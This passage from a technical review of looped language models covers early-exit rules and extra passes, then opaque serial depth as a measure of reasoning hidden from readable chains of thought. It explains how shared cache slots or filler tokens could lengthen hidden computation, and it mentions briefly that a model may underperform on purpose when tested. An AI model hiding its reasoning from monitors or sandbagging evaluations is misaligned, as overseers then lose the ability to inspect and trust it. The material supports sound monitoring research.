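With *q* = 0.5, the model stops after pass 3. With *q* = 0.3 it would stop after pass 2, and with *q* = 0.9 it would run all four. The same gate values and threshold always give the same exit, because the model doesn't sample from the probabilities. Graves's rule would also stop after pass 3, because 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.70 is more than 0.99. But it would output a weighted average of the vectors from all three passes, while Ouro uses only the vector from the third.

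During pretraining Ouro runs every pass, and the loss for each token is

*p*(1) × loss(1) + … + *p*(4) × loss(4) − β × entropy of *p*

The entropy is highest when the exit probabilities are equal. Zhu and colleagues added the entropy term because without it the gate gradually moves all the probability to the last pass. Later passes predict a little better, so the gate gives them more weight. They then get more of the training signal and improve further.

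In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. For each token and pass, they measure *I*, how much that pass lowered the prediction loss (or zero if it didn't). The target probability of continuing is σ(50 × (*I* − 0.005)). A pass that lowers the loss by 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, a clear signal to continue. A pass that brings no improvement gives σ(−0.25), or about 0.44, which is only a weak signal to stop. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless describe the target as close to 0 when the gains have stalled.

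### Stopping when the prediction settles

Huginn has no gate. Geiping and colleagues instead compare its next-token probabilities after successive passes, measuring the difference between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When the divergence falls below 0.0005, the model stops and picks a token.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. If another pass moves the probability of the first from 80% to 81%, the divergence is about 0.0003 and the loop stops. A move from 80% to 82% gives about 0.0013, so the loop continues.

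Huginn can use this test without any training for it. On MT-Bench, a conversational benchmark, it scored 5.56 with early exits and 5.63 without. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more passes on average than questions about high school mathematics. The test measures how many passes a prediction takes to settle, which may have little to do with how hard a person would find the question.

A related test uses the state vectors instead of the predictions. It divides the length of the change in the state by the length of the state, and the model stops looping when the ratio is small. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Hierarchical Visual Cues Injection* (2026) describes this test in a model that reads both images and text, with a cap of 32 passes. The first token took about 25 passes on average across four benchmarks. When the model also received visual information at several scales, the averages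 fell to between 14.5 and 18.1.

A prediction can also stop changing while it is still uncertain. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) found that the KL test often stopped its small models too early for this reason. Also requiring the prediction to have low entropy before the loop ended gave better results.

### Do learned gates track difficulty?

A gate like Ouro's controls when the model stops and, during training, how much each pass counts in the loss. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated the two effects. They trained four-layer transformers to do arithmetic modulo 23 in up to six passes. The expressions put each operation before its numbers, so "+ × 3 5 9" means 3 × 5 + 9, which is 24, or 1 modulo 23. The number of operations in an expression, up to 10, gives a simple measure of its difficulty.

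Some of the models learned a stopping gate along with the task. Others had no gate and trained with fixed weights on the passes, either equal or larger for early passes. For these, the researchers added a rule after training that ended the loop when the margin between the two highest-scoring answers was large enough.

The learned gates did track difficulty, giving more probability to later passes when an expression had more operations. But the models with gates needed more passes to reach the same accuracy:

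| Weighting of passes in training | Exit rule | Average passes for 95% accuracy | For 98% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring early passes | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Gate, encouraged to favour early passes | Linear gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Gate, encouraged to favour early passes | Two-layer gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |
| Fixed, equal | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
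| Gate, encouraged to spread evenly | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| Gate, encouraged to spread evenly | Two-layer gate | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |

Even a fixed count did better than the gates here. The model with fixed weights favouring early passes reached 95% in an average of 2.5 passes.

To find the cause, Popescu and colleagues froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates stopped the model at good points if it had been trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the original gate if it had learned one from the start. A gate can therefore represent a good stopping rule. The problem is training it together with the model, which makes the intermediate passes less accurate. One model trained this way scored 76.1% after all six passes, compared with 100.0% for a model trained with fixed weights.

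They then tested the released Ouro models on six benchmarks each. For each model and benchmark, they compared the gate with the best simple rule, such as a confidence threshold or a convergence test. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the 12 cases and used fewer passes in seven, including three where it did both. Many of the differences in accuracy were small and came from single runs, so Ouro's gate seems to do about as well as a rule that needs no training.

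*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that Ouro adapts its number of passes to individual tokens. Almost no tokens exited after the first pass. Most exited after the second or third, depending largely on the operator's threshold. In the versions of Ouro trained for long reasoning, with a threshold of 0.3, about 80% of generated tokens exited after the second pass. Tokens also tended to exit at the same pass as their neighbours.

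Mishra and colleagues blame the entropy term because Zhu and colleagues applied it to each token separately, which rewards the gate for spreading its probability over all four passes even when a token is easy. Mishra and colleagues propose applying the term to the average over a training batch instead. The gate could then commit to one pass for an easy token and four for a hard one, as long as depths varied across the batch.

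*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) also found the gate rather unresponsive. Adding noise to the starting vectors hardly changed the average exit probability in either Ouro model. Popescu and colleagues' gates may have tracked difficulty better because their task varied it so regularly.

### More passes on the same questions

With a fixed count for every token, most of Ouro's improvement comes by the third pass. Mishra and colleagues measured these scores:

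| Model | Test | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | MMLU | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 |
| Ouro-1.4B | MMLU-Pro | 16.2 | 43.4 | 47.1 |
| Ouro-1.4B | GSM8K | 58.8 | 74.2 | 76.6 |
| Ouro-1.4B | MATH500 | 36.4 | 61.9 | 64.2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | Average of six reasoning tests | 48.9 | 61.8 | 62.1 |

The MATH500 score with four passes is far below the 82.4 that Zhu and colleagues reported, so comparing scores within a row is safer than comparing them with those in other papers. Cutting the number of passes to two lowers the MMLU score much less than the other scores. MMLU only compares the probabilities of given answers, while the other tests require the model to write a solution, where small errors in each token may add up.

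Early exits are less feasible in Nanbeige4.2-3B. When Mishra and colleagues ran it with one pass instead of two, its text degenerated and its scores fell to zero.

Huginn's accuracy levels off later, after a number of passes that depends on the task. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, it scored 84.8% with four passes, 91.5% with eight, 93.6% with 16 and 93.5% with 32. On GSM8K it continued to benefit from more passes. Accuracy also levels off later when the prompt contains more text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Geiping and colleagues found that it levelled off after 8 to 12 passes with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 passes with one example, and after 32 passes with 25 to 50 examples. The extra passes seem to help the model use the additional information.

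Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) ran both models well past these points in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*. One task was to work out the output of a small Boolean circuit, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. Ouro-2.6B scored 53.0% with one pass, peaked at 64.2% with the four it was trained for, and fell slowly to 58.3% with 32. Huginn scored 44.8% with 32 passes and 45.1% with 256. Its loop stayed stable throughout, but because both scores are below 50%, we can't tell from this test whether a long loop preserves an ability Huginn has.

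### Chains longer than those in training

Kohli and colleagues tested whether extra passes let a model solve problems harder than those it saw in training. Their task resembles the box puzzle, except that there are ten tables instead of one and the model has to memorise them. The tables describe an artificial world of 200 entities and 10 relations, which gives 2,000 facts such as "relation 3 leads from entity 17 to entity 52". Each question names a starting entity and a list of relations. The model has to follow the relations in order and name the last entity without writing out any intermediate steps.

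The models repeated a block of four layers. Some were trained with a fixed number of passes, from one to eight, and others with a random number between two and eight for each batch. Training started with short chains and added longer ones whenever accuracy on the current length reached 95%. A model trained with six passes reached chains of 13 steps, and one trained with eight passes reached 16.

The models struggled with longer chains when they ran for their usual number of passes. With more passes at test time, the six-pass model could follow chains of up to 17 steps and the eight-pass model up to 24. This worked only for models trained with more than four passes.

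The eight-pass model had also seen longer chains, which might explain its advantage. Kohli and colleagues therefore retrained all the models on chains of at most 12 steps. The six-pass model then reached 14 steps, while the eight-pass model and the one with random pass counts both reached 19. Training with more passes thus lets a model handle longer chains even when the data is the same.

But the extra passes help only up to a point. The gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the next most likely answer grew at first, peaked and then shrank with every further pass. The model trained with random pass counts did no better on longer chains after about 15 passes. Researchers call this overthinking. Training with random pass counts slowed the decline, but feeding the input back in on every pass, which had helped in earlier work on other tasks, did not prevent it.

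Kohli and colleagues also tested combinations of two facts that the model had seen only separately in training. An ordinary four-layer transformer never learned to combine such facts, and neither did an eight-layer one that used as much computation as two passes of the loop. The looped model learned to do it with two passes, after thousands of rounds of training. An ordinary network may store a fact only in its early layers, where the second step of the combination can't use it. A loop reuses the same weights on each pass, so the fact is available at both steps.

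These are small models trained on one artificial task, and even the best followed chains only about one and a half times beyond its training length. This is good evidence that a loop can learn a reusable step, but the models did not learn the `while` loop from the box puzzle, which would let them follow chains of any length.

### What keeps extra passes usable

Viakhirev and colleagues looked for the part of the design that lets a model run for more iterations than it was trained on. Ouro rescales its state vectors at the end of every pass, before they go back to the first layer, while Huginn applies the corresponding step only once, just before the output. Repeated rescaling keeps the vectors from growing, so one might expect it to be essential for running extra iterations.

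Removing it from Ouro did break the model. On the Boolean circuits, Ouro-2.6B fell to 50.0% with two passes, 5.8% with three and zero with four. But the vectors never grew much beyond twice their original length. The model had stopped giving either of the two permitted answers. At first it spread its probability over almost the entire vocabulary, and by 32 passes it had mostly settled on a single irrelevant token.

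The researchers then trained small models from scratch, 16 with the rescaling and 16 without, all with four passes. Their average accuracy on the Boolean circuits was:

| Passes at test time | With rescaling | Without rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 94.8% |
| 4 (as in training) | 96.3% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 77.2% | 99.7% |
| 16 | 61.8% | 98.1% |
| 32 | 58.4% | 93.2% |

So a model that has never had the rescaling doesn't need it, and does better without it at all other iteration counts. Ouro broke because its last layers had adapted to the states that its original loop produced. Further experiments on the small models support this explanation. After the rescaling was removed from a model trained with it, retraining the output stage recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, and retraining the last layer of the block as well recovered all of it.

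They suggest that the models without rescaling last longer because their vectors, which grow to almost five times the original length over the passes, change by a smaller proportion with each new pass, so the loop settles down. Rescaling keeps every change equally large. They did not measure the size of these changes, so this remains a hypothesis.

In these experiments, the extra passes only preserved an answer the model could already find. They did not help it solve circuits deeper than those in training, although extra passes did help with deeper chains of facts in Kohli and colleagues' work. Accuracy that stays flat with more passes is therefore weak evidence that a model is using them.

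Comparing models at the same number of passes can also mislead if they were trained for different numbers. With 32 passes, a six-layer block trained for four passes scored 90.7% and a 24-layer network trained for one pass scored 49.0%, but the block was running for eight times its training count and the network for 32 times. When each ran for eight times its training count, which also equalises the computation, the scores were 90.7% and 82.8%. With six models of each kind, that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

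### A `while` loop or a `for` loop?

*Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016) describes Graves's method as "a differentiable implementation of a while loop". The description fits his networks well because each ran until its halting values added up to the threshold, and after training the cap of 100 steps had no practical effect.

Huginn with the KL test also loops until a condition holds or it reaches a cap. But the condition is added at inference. In training, the number of passes was chosen at random, regardless of the text, so the model never learned when to stop.

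Ouro is much closer to a fixed schedule, partly because of the KV cache. Suppose one token exits after the second pass and the next token needs a third. On its third pass, the new token's attention looks for third-pass keys and values from the earlier token, which don't exist if that token really stopped. Mishra and colleagues report that Ouro's released code avoids the gap by running every pass for every token. In outline, it does this:

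```
states = []
for t in range(4):
    h = F(h)
    states.append(h)
return states[exit_pass]
```

The gate then only selects which of the four finished results to use. It changes the answer but saves no computation, and a diagram of the code's control flow would show a loop with a fixed number of iterations.

Standard serving software also favors a fixed number of passes. Zhu and colleagues wanted to train Ouro further with reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate large amounts of text quickly. The usual programs for this, vLLM and SGLang, get their speed from a fixed sequence of operations, which a variable number of passes breaks. The team tried generating with all four passes and choosing an exit afterwards, and also tried training with four passes throughout, but neither approach improved the model.

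A model can actually skip a token's remaining passes if later tokens can use whatever the cache contains. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn attend to the deepest keys and values available for each earlier token, and Mishra and colleagues found that much the same method works on Ouro without retraining. The 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ouro averaged 2.83 passes per generated token and scored 62.3% over six tests, compared with 62.1% when every token got four passes. A fixed count of three passes scored 61.8%, so the gate did only slightly better than a lower fixed count.

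The gate was more useful at a lower threshold. With an average of 2.24 passes, the model scored 58.4%, almost ten points more than with two passes for every token. Only about a fifth of the generated tokens went beyond the second pass. This suggests the gate selects tokens where another pass helps, although extra passes on random tokens might also have raised the score.

Ouro's released code runs a fixed number of passes and doesn't carry out the model's early exit. Huginn can run a conditional loop, but tests so far give little reason to expect better answers after the first few dozen passes.

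## How much computation can pass between readable words?

Korbak and colleagues argue that a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through a transformer's text, but they give no figure for that length. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a way to calculate one. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can run without an intermediate step that people can read.

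### Measuring depth on a graph

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth by breaking the whole computation into simple operations and drawing it as a graph. Each node combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Arrows lead from each result to the operations that use it, and the depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. They use this measure instead of counting layers, which would be simpler, because "layer" has no fixed meaning. A normalisation step could count as a layer or as part of one, and an attention layer contains more steps in sequence than a single matrix multiplication.

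Depth measures how long a computation would take with unlimited processors, regardless of how much work they do in parallel. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but the depth is only three, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. In general, a sum of *n* numbers has a depth of ⌈log₂ *n*⌉.

For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies an activation function (1), for a depth of 2. The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the activation function (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a depth of 3.

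Many graphs can compute the same function. The definition uses the shallowest one whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without that limit, a table with the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest graph for a real network, so researchers start from the network's own operations, remove unnecessary steps and report the remaining depth as an upper bound.

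To measure a whole piece of generated text, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join up copies of the network, one for each token. They mark the nodes that people can read and look for the longest path that avoids them. In an ordinary transformer every token is a marked node, and paths through the KV cache only lead upwards through the layers. The answer is therefore the depth of one forward pass, however long the text is. Other designs behave differently:

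| Design | What opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Number of layers |
| Recurrent layers running across positions | Layers plus tokens |
| Continuous thoughts | Layers times thoughts |
| Stored activations that the model can reread and update between queries | No limit |

The table leaves out factors that grow only as the logarithm of the model's width or the length of the text.

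Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand. The bound was 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version, which has 26 layers, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, which has 62. They also released a program that does the calculation in seconds, but its results are about 28% higher. The program gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But their example had 28 layers and a 512-token context, while the Gemma model had 48 layers and a 128,000-token context, so the mixture-of-experts design may explain little of the difference.

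### Which points count as readable

The result depends heavily on which nodes the researcher marks as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many tokens at once and refines them repeatedly, passing both text and vectors between steps. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) first put its opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. When they counted the intermediate states as interpretable, the ratio fell to 1.1.

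Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can use the node's contents to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to ask whether training pushed the node towards imitating human text, without strong pressure in other directions. They acknowledge that both require judgement.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose stricter rules that a developer can apply before training a model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an earlier version on its blog. They call a readable point a natural-language-rooted node, and their measure is NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

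- Pretraining taught the model to produce text, or other material that people understand, at that point. Code and images qualify.
- The point can output only tokens whose meanings came from pretraining, apart from a few markers with clear meanings, such as the end of a text.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

They add that training must not send gradients back through the point, although they think the other conditions already imply this.

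Coconut's thoughts do not meet the conditions because they are vectors and training adjusts them through backpropagation. A model that reasons in newly invented tokens also fails, even though each token is a single symbol that anyone could copy down. Without the third condition, a developer could train a model to translate its activations into long paragraphs and back at every step, and then claim that it reasons in text.

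The two papers disagree about Soft Thinking, which feeds the model a weighted mixture of tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the mixtures as interpretable, because they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model never saw such mixtures in pretraining. After 1,000 steps of Soft Thinking, the opaque depth is that of one forward pass by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition and 1,000 forward passes by Sheffield and colleagues'.

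NLS depth also doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the text. If reinforcement learning led a model to write "banana" for box 4, its tokens would still count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a figure that developers can calculate in advance. They considered requiring the text to stay legible, but worried that companies would then train models to produce clean-looking English, which could make the reasoning less honest.

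### Working out the number

Sheffield and colleagues allow each node to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, with up to 10²⁶ nodes in the graph. One node can then multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the results and apply an activation function, which would take several nodes under the earlier definition. They get 1,954 for the smallest of the Gemma 3 models above, less than half the earlier 4,490. Because the definitions differ, figures from the two papers are not comparable.

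For a standard transformer, they give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is the length of the vector at each position. Nearly all the depth comes from large sums. In each layer, three of these are over the hidden vector, and a fourth is over the vector inside the feed-forward part, assumed to be four times as long. These four sums give the first term and 2 of the 17. Comparing a query with a key takes a sum over about 128 numbers, which adds 7, and smaller operations add the remaining 8. The weighted sum over all positions gives the context-length term.

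Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The hidden size is 2¹³, so the first term is 4 × 13 = 52. The context length is 2¹⁷, which adds 17. Each layer then has a depth of 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160.

Doubling the hidden size would add only 240 to this, and doubling the context only 60. Doubling the number of layers would add 5,160. Repeating the whole stack has the same effect as adding layers:

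| Use of the 60 layers | Passes on the longest hidden path | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought of any length | 1 | 5,160 |
| Whole stack looped four times per token | 4 | 20,640 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 1,000 | about 5.2 million |

Sheffield and colleagues say that no open model that reasons in written text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. The four-loop model's depth is a little above 17,000, and the continuous-thought model's is about 300 times that figure.

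Huginn is still below the ceiling. For its hidden size of 5,280 and the 4,096-token sequences used in training, the formula gives 81 per layer, or about 10,700 for the 132 layers of a 32-pass run. This total leaves out small extras, such as the adapter at the start of each pass.

### When passes share a cache

These figures for looped models assume that each pass keeps its own keys and values. A new token on its third pass then reads only what earlier tokens computed on their third pass. Information can move to a later token or a later pass, but never back to an earlier pass. A hidden path can therefore be no longer than one token's sequence of passes, even if it crosses a thousand tokens.

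Separate caches take up a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues tried giving each token in Huginn a fixed number of cache slots, *k*. Pass *i* reads and writes slot *i* mod *k*, so once every slot has been used, later passes overwrite them in order from the beginning.

Suppose a model makes ten passes per token and has five slots:

| Slot | Contents after pass 5 | Contents after pass 10 |
|---|---|---|
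| 1 | pass 1 | pass 6 |
| 2 | pass 2 | pass 7 |
| 3 | pass 3 | pass 8 |
| 4 | pass 4 | pass 9 |
| 5 | pass 5 | pass 10 |

The path between tokens then works like this:

1. Token A fills the five slots on its first five passes.
2. On pass 6, it overwrites slot 1 with keys and values from a state that has already been through five passes.
3. Token B begins its first pass and reads slot 1 from token A, so it starts with the results of those five passes.
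4. By its own sixth pass, token B has done five more passes of work on those results, and it stores the outcome in its slot 1.
5. Token C reads that slot on its first pass, and so on.

In the box puzzle, the model could follow five slips to box 3 while processing token A, store the 3 in slot 1, and continue from there while processing token B.

Every token still gets ten passes, but each new token makes the longest hidden path five passes longer. If each pass runs the 60-layer stack from the example, 1,000 tokens allow a path of 999 × 5 + 10 = 5,005 passes. That is an NLS depth of about 26 million, compared with 51,600 for separate caches. The words don't have to contain any of the reasoning. Because each filler token provides another ten passes and another set of slots, this model could gain depth by writing filler, which an ordinary transformer can't do.

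Sheffield and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Huginn's shared cache, which they say makes depth grow linearly with the number of tokens. Geiping and colleagues' paper describes three features that could create such a path:

- **Reused slots.** Their example has 16 slots, so pass 17 overwrites pass 1. With 32 passes, each token adds 16 passes to the path. They also tested four slots, where slot 1 ends up holding the results of pass 29 and each token adds 28. Saving more memory therefore allows a longer hidden path.
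- **Early exits.** A new token can read an earlier token's deepest available entry. If it does this only to replace a missing entry, information still moves only from earlier passes to later ones. If it reads the deepest entry on every pass, its first pass can use the results of an earlier token's last.
- **Warm starts.** The loop for a new token can begin from the previous token's final state instead of random noise. This links the last pass for one token directly to the first pass for the next. It reduced the average number of passes needed to settle by one or two.

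Huginn's optional settings provide this path, but there is little reason to think the released model uses it much. Geiping and colleagues switched these features on after training, so the model was not trained to send intermediate results this way. With four shared cache slots, Huginn scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.66 for the ordinary 32-pass version, a difference well within the margin of error. Sharing the cache did no obvious harm, but the test didn't require long chains of hidden steps. Huginn's training also encouraged it to settle into the same state from any starting point, which would tend to erase whatever a warm start carried over. A model trained with a shared cache from the beginning might learn to use the path.

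A developer can save memory without opening this path by ensuring that no pass reads an entry from a later pass. An outsider can't tell from the loop count alone whether the developer has done this. A depth figure, such as OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, doesn't settle the question either unless it covers the whole generated text.

### Is a loop any worse than a deeper stack?

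With separate caches, running 60 layers twice gives the same NLS depth as running 120 different layers once. The unrolled loop is a 120-layer stack whose second half has the same weights as the first. An ordinary 120-layer model could also have those weights, so it can do everything the looped model can, and more. At equal depth, a loop therefore gives a model no extra room for hidden reasoning.

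Doubling a loop count increases depth without adding parameters, and the operator of a recurrent-depth model can do it even after release. Sheffield and colleagues therefore think the most important figure to track is the greatest depth a system reaches in practice.

Depth has grown slowly without loops. Sheffield and colleagues find that, among open models, it rises roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Under a common rule for allocating training compute, depth therefore rises roughly as the eighth root of compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, per year and double every three to four years. A developer can double depth immediately by running an existing stack of layers twice.

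Repeated layers may also contribute less than distinct ones, which the formula does not account for. The difference probably depends on how repetitive the task is, since LoopFormer did slightly worse than an equally deep stack of distinct layers on language tasks, while a looped layer matched separate ones on *p*-hop.

Extra passes can also add depth without adding ability. Geiping and colleagues found that eight passes, or 36 layers, brought Huginn close to its best score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The other 96 layers of a 32-pass run count fully towards its NLS depth but hardly affect that score. At 256 passes, Huginn's depth under the formula is about 83,000, almost five times the ceiling for open written-reasoning models. Tests so far give little reason to expect better answers from so many passes.

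### Where the count misleads

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. The procedure has no learned parameters and handles very little information, so it can't be doing any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call the high figure a flaw in their definition. But leaving out the procedure shortens the deepest path by only 25%, so the model must have other long paths.

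Kimi-K3 is a harder case. Some of its layers carry a running summary across positions, which software normally updates one token at a time. A parallel calculation can produce the same result, and its depth grows much more slowly than the number of tokens. Because the definition uses the shallowest known graph, Kimi-K3's depth increases moderately rather than enormously. Sheffield and colleagues find this increase somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same increase from stacking more layers. They suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

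In the box puzzle, finding a shallower graph can greatly reduce the reported depth. If someone could prove that a loop with 1,000 passes only looked up one slip on each pass, its true depth would be close to that of about ten rounds of doubling. Without such a proof, the researcher has to report all 1,000 passes. A low figure is therefore informative because it is an upper limit on the model's depth, but a high figure may only mean that nobody has found a shallower graph.

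NLS depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. If a thousand agents exchanged vectors instead of text, their longest chain of steps might be no longer than that of one recurrent model running for the same time, but together they would do far more hidden computation. Sheffield and colleagues propose tracking this separately, as the largest amount of computation done by any group of models that communicate without readable text.

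### Depth that a model has but doesn't use

A high NLS depth doesn't mean a model reasons for that many steps. With 32 passes, Huginn reliably added two numbers of up to four or five digits, but it rarely added four or five single-digit numbers correctly. A person would need only a few steps to add those single-digit numbers, while Huginn's graph is more than 10,000 operations deep.

The full-bandwidth transformer shows a similar gap. A 420-token solution counts as 420 forward passes of depth, but Wang and colleagues could reconstruct the model's internal state almost exactly with three passes. Further training could lead the model to use more of its depth without changing its architecture or NLS depth.

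Researchers can test more directly what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues support such tests but explain why they can't replace a measure of depth. A model told to answer at once may not try its hardest, or may underperform on purpose, and training it to try harder may teach it new abilities. The results also arrive only after the developer has paid to train the model, whereas its NLS depth can be calculated from its design beforehand. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their designs secret publish the depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both the same way.

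## What happens to circuit analysis when layers are reused?

Researchers describe a circuit in an ordinary transformer by giving each part an address, such as head 3 in layer 9. That head runs once per token, so the address identifies a single step of the computation. In a looped model, a head in a reused layer runs on every pass with the same weights but different inputs. It may do the same job each time, or retrieve a fact on the first pass and do nothing useful on the fourth.

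The nodes of a circuit are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, although *APP* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes use single query, key and value activations. The edges are the connections that carry one node's output to another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how people find circuits by hand. They pick a behaviour the model performs reliably, decide what counts as a node, intervene to see which nodes and edges matter, and then work out what each one does.

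The standard intervention is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, saves one component's output from the first run, inserts it into the second, and checks how the answer changes. If inserting an output from a corrupted prompt makes a correct answer wrong, the component was necessary. Ablation, a cruder method, removes the component's output or replaces it with an average.

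### Unrolling the loop or describing its body

One way to apply these methods to a loop is to unroll it and give each pass its own nodes. A block of two layers, each with four attention heads and one feed-forward network, has ten nodes per pass. Each node can send information directly to every node in later layers. Each head can also send to the feed-forward network in its own layer, but not to the other heads there. This gives 33 edges within each pass.

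| | Nodes | Edges between components |
|---|---|---|
| The block run once | 10 | 33 |
| The block unrolled over eight passes | 80 | 3,064 |

Eight passes multiply the nodes by eight and the edges by about 93, because almost every component can now reach almost every later one. (The count assumes that a component's output stays in the residual stream from one pass to the next. In Huginn, the adapter at the start of each pass transforms it first.)

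Researchers can unroll more coarsely to keep the graph small. *The Ignition Index* (2026) records Huginn's activations once per pass and treats each pass as a "pseudo-layer". With 32 passes, two prelude layers and two coda layers, this gives 36 points instead of one for each of the 132 unrolled layers, but it can't show which of the four core layers caused a given change within a pass.

The larger graph also takes more compute to test. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), the number of forward passes needed to patch *k* components on *n* examples is proportional to *nk*. With 100 examples, the ten nodes above need about 1,000 passes and the 80 unrolled nodes need 8,000. Testing every unrolled edge separately would take more than 300,000. Edge attribution patching takes much less compute because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every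 edge at once. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that it needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

So computing time is probably not the main obstacle. But the gradient estimate is a linear approximation, and in a loop, a change on an early pass goes through the same nonlinear block many more times before it reaches the answer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested a related linear method for interpreting hidden states. According to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, the method failed at Ouro's loop boundaries and worked for only about two passes in Huginn. It would be wise to check the gradient estimates against real patches, at least for edges that cross several passes.

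An analysis can describe the block once instead of unrolling it, and include the state the block receives and the state it passes on. In the small example, this description has 54 edges regardless of the number of passes: the original 33, ten from the incoming state to the components, ten from the components to the outgoing state, and one directly from the incoming state to the outgoing state. Similarly, a decompiler writes a `while` loop instead of repeating the body for every iteration.

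The short description is accurate only if the block does the same thing on every pass or its behaviour changes in a way that can be stated briefly. For example, if it looks up a box on odd passes and combines tables on even ones, the analyst can write an `if` inside the loop. If its heads do something different on every pass, the description is no shorter than the unrolled graph.

### Removing a weight and patching a pass

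In the formula *h*(*t*+1) = *F*(*h*(*t*), *x*), removing a head's weights changes *F*, so it affects every pass. Patching that head's output on pass 3 doesn't change *F* and affects only that pass and later ones.

Deleting a head's weights and patching its output on one pass can give quite different results in the box puzzle. Suppose one attention head does the lookup, and the correct route is 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 3. If a researcher deletes the head's weights, all five lookups fail and the state never leaves box 1. Now suppose the researcher keeps the weights and runs a second prompt that starts from box 8, where the head fetches a 5 on pass 3. The researcher then inserts that 5 into pass 3 of the first run, replacing the 2. The last two passes go from 5 to 1 and from 1 to 4, so the model answers 4. The deletion shows that the model needs the head on at least one pass, but only the patch shows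 that the output of pass 3 is the input to the next lookup.

In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well an edit to shared weights can target a particular group of passes through a loop. They used gradients to find the feed-forward weights that mattered most during those passes, then disturbed them. The damage built up steadily from pass to pass and was no greater inside the chosen group than outside it. They therefore argue that circuit analysis of looped models should treat each component at each pass as a separate node and limit its claims to activations.

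Reusing layers complicates removing a behaviour as well as understanding it. If a researcher found a harmful step on pass 6, editing the weights would also change what those weights do on the first five passes. The researcher could instead block the step by altering the activations on pass 6 in software, but the weights would still be able to produce it.

### The cycle inside each pass

Researchers can measure how much a block's work changes between passes. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues ran four models for 128 passes on 256 GSM8K problems. They treated the state after the last pass as an approximate fixed point, a state that another pass would leave almost unchanged, and measured how quickly the earlier states approached it. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model retrofitted with a loop settled quickly, but Ouro-1.4B kept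 drifting.

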